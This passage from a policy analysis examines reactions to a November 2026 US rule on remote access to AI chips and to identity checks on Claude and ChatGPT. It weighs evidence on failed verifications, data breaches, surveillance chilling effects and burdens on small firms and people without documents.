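VPN companies sell privacy, so they had an unusually strong reason to leave. A business that already runs its software on Amazon's cloud would find it much harder to move, and might not mind showing its registration papers. Customers with small, simple computing jobs are probably the most likely to leave, and they matter least to anyone trying to detect large training runs.

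### First responses to the November 2026 rule

BIS issued its rule on remote access without the usual notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so companies and governments learned the details only days before the rule took effect. The first reactions come mostly from official statements, analysts and the stock market.

China objected immediately. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and said the United States was interfering in trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In a statement in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted.

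Singapore was much more restrained. Two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how to provide "trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). They also said Singapore doesn't condone companies using their association with it to evade other countries' export controls. Malaysia told its data centre operators to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

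These responses don't necessarily mean that either government approves of the rule. Both countries' data centres depend on American chips, and the Commerce Department has said it could impose wider restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that American investigators did little to help, despite repeated requests, with a Singaporean investigation into server purchases that includes the American supplier Super Micro.

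Brazil is the least obvious of the five countries that now need a licence for advanced chips. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation suggested that officials may worry about Brazil's weaker rules on disclosing who runs a company. He said he didn't follow the country closely, so this is a guess. Fedasiuk supports the rule and calls it long overdue, but says its success will depend on enforcement. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, also welcomed it, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

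Investors expected the rule to hurt some businesses. Shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, which credits The Edge Malaysia. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of investment in data centres since 2021. The one-day fall in share prices may overstate or understate the eventual damage.

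Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that lenders won't finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive, and that some Malaysian deals were on hold before the announcement. Part of any slowdown may therefore have other causes.

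Operators also have to find out who their customers' customers are, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. A reseller has a commercial reason to withhold its customer list, because the operator could use it to approach those customers directly. The operator could add a disclosure clause when the contract is renewed, but the 90 days that BIS allows for existing services may run out first.

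### Reactions to identity checks on Claude and ChatGPT

When Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026, people complained online that the check invaded users' privacy. The Free Press Journal reported that some called it a "dealbreaker" and said they were cancelling their subscriptions or moving to competitors. Others thought the check would help Anthropic's rivals, because ChatGPT and Google's Gemini didn't require identity documents for ordinary use.

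In June, some ChatGPT users posted screenshots of a request for a document and a live selfie. OpenAI uses software to estimate whether a user is under 18, and adults wrongly identified as minors can show identification to remove the restrictions. *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, quoted anonymous comments about the check. One person asked how it differed from opening a bank account, and another suggested switching at once to a local model, which runs on the user's own computer.

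This evidence consists of social media posts, which show that some users were angry but not how many, or whether they left. Neither article includes a count of cancellations or any follow-up with the people who threatened to leave. People who pass the check without trouble have little reason to post about it. Anyone who did switch to a local model would usually have had to accept a less capable one.

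People's stated views on privacy are a poor guide to their behavior. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered some students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. Most of these students gave real addresses, including many who had said they cared about privacy.

But identity checks can change behaviour when a substitute is easy to find. David Lang and colleagues studied American states that required pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. Searches fell by 51% for the largest site that complied and rose by 48% for the largest site that did not. Searches for VPNs, which can get around such checks, rose by 24%. In many of these states the complying site blocked all visitors instead of checking their ages, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect of age checks.

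AI users can also switch to a rival, most easily for tasks that many models handle well. A security tester who needs the strongest model has fewer alternatives. Checks limited to special functions should therefore drive away fewer people than checks on everyone who opens an account.

### Failed checks and stolen documents

Some honest people fail identity checks. Kaniz Fatima and colleagues tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document, using 3,991 volunteers. One product worked about equally well for every demographic group, but rejected roughly one genuine person in ten. Another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than other people. The results don't show how Persona, the company that checks Claude users' identities, would have performed.

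If a developer checked 100,000 genuine users with a product that rejected one in ten, about 10,000 would fail at first. Many would pass on a second attempt with better lighting, but even if nine out of ten did, 1,000 people would still need help from staff. The right to appeal matters a lot at that scale, but OpenAI's staff can't override a failed result.

Users also have reason to worry that the images could be exposed. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which verified identities for companies including TikTok and Uber, had left login details for one of its systems exposed online for more than a year. AU10TIX said it had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Users had submitted the photos to appeal decisions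 about their age.

These incidents are relevant to Anthropic's arrangement with Persona. Anthropic doesn't keep the images on its own servers, so a thief who breaks into Anthropic won't find them there. But this doesn't remove the risk of theft, and a verification company with many clients may be a more valuable target than any single client.

### What opinion surveys show

Americans tend to support checks that protect children but distrust the organisations that would hold the data. In a Pew Research Center survey of 8,842 American adults in autumn 2023, 71% favoured requiring people to verify their age before using social media. In another Pew survey that year, of 5,101 adults, 71% were very or somewhat concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them, and 81% had the same concern about companies.

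Neither survey included questions about AI, and a question about protecting children is likely to attract more support than one about reporting large cloud customers. But the results suggest that support for identity checks in an opinion poll would depend heavily on whether respondents were told who would keep the records.

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices for developers of very advanced AI, including KYC checks before giving people access to powerful models. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with all 50 practices. They specialised in AI safety and governance, and some worked for the companies concerned, so they can't represent ordinary users, who would have to show identity documents.

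### Whether people ask different questions when watched

In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Jonathon Penney examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Visits had been rising before the news, but they dropped immediately after it and then continued to decline. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect on Google, where people searched less for terms they might expect to get them into trouble with the US government.

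Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so other news could explain part of the change. Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided this problem with an experiment on 255 participants. She reminded a randomly chosen group of them that the government might monitor their online activity. The reminder made some people less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular. The effect was strongest among those who considered the monitoring justified.

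People may react differently to an identity check on a chatbot than to the surveillance revealed in 2013, which was secret. They know about the check and can see a benefit in passing it. But someone may tell a chatbot far more about an illness or a legal problem than they would type into a search engine. If an identity check made that person stop asking, the developer would see only that they used the service less.

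Cloud providers can't normally read the code or data of customers who rent accelerators. A company might still avoid an unusual but lawful project if it expected its computing use to attract questions. Such avoidance would be hard to detect, because nobody keeps a record of projects that companies decide not to start.

### Who bears the burden

Identity checks most directly affect people without accepted documents. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated from a 2023 survey that more than 7 million voting-age American citizens had no current government photo ID. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. Many of them don't use AI or have internet access, but those who do can't pass the checks by retaking a selfie.

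Dissidents may have identity documents but be afraid to use them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition points out that people under repressive governments rely on VPNs and similar services for privacy. The 2024 proposal would have counted nearly all of them as foreign customers, whose details the provider had to keep. A dissident would have had to trust the provider to withhold those details from the dissident's government and protect them from thieves.

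Small firms pay more per customer for the same checks, and the 2024 proposal would have affected many of them. The Commerce Department counted about 1,800 American telecommunications resellers, 99% of which had fewer than 500 employees, though it didn't know how many sold cloud services. A small reseller could pay a verification company to do the checks, but it would still have to redesign its sign-up process and keep the records secure.

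The November 2026 rule burdens some cloud operators more than others because of where their companies are based. A Singaporean cloud company needs a licence for advanced chips in Singapore even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American competitor there is exempt from the country licence. Hendrichs says the rule also affects telecoms companies, research institutes and government AI projects, because they want to own their chips. It should affect customers who rent from an American cloud less, which gives customers a reason to choose one over a local competitor.

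BIS can defend this difference on practical grounds, since it can more easily investigate and punish American companies. But the rule gives American clouds a commercial advantage over foreign operators that have done nothing wrong. Chinese companies that have done nothing wrong can also lose access to rented chips.

### What might make the checks more acceptable

Several critics of the 2024 proposal suggested changes. Microsoft asked Commerce to drop data that providers didn't need and focus on the most useful information, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). The Computer & Communications Industry Association preferred the exemption for providers with good anti-abuse programmes. However, Commerce could withdraw an exemption at any time, and the proposal offered no notice, appeal or grace period. A company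 could therefore spend heavily on qualifying and still have to build the identification programme later. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, explored letting providers qualify through a consortium, which might help small firms share the cost.

These comments are only weak evidence of what would raise acceptance, because a group that gets the changes it requested may still oppose the rule. The history of cold medicine is more informative, because manufacturers paid for a tracking system when they faced prescription-only laws. Cloud providers might likewise accept identity checks more readily if the alternative were a ban on foreign customers, though they would be accepting them under pressure.

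For individual users, a developer can limit checks to the functions that need them, delete the images quickly and let people appeal to a human. An adult whom OpenAI's software wrongly classifies as a child can decline to show a document and still use a restricted version of ChatGPT. This is easier to accept than losing the account, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a restricted function for work.

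Some requests would make checks easier for customers to accept but less useful. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to let providers rely on a customer's own statement about whether it was training a large AI model. That would spare honest customers many questions, but a dishonest customer could pass the check by signing a false statement. A provider could reduce that risk by comparing the statement with the number of chip-hours the customer used.
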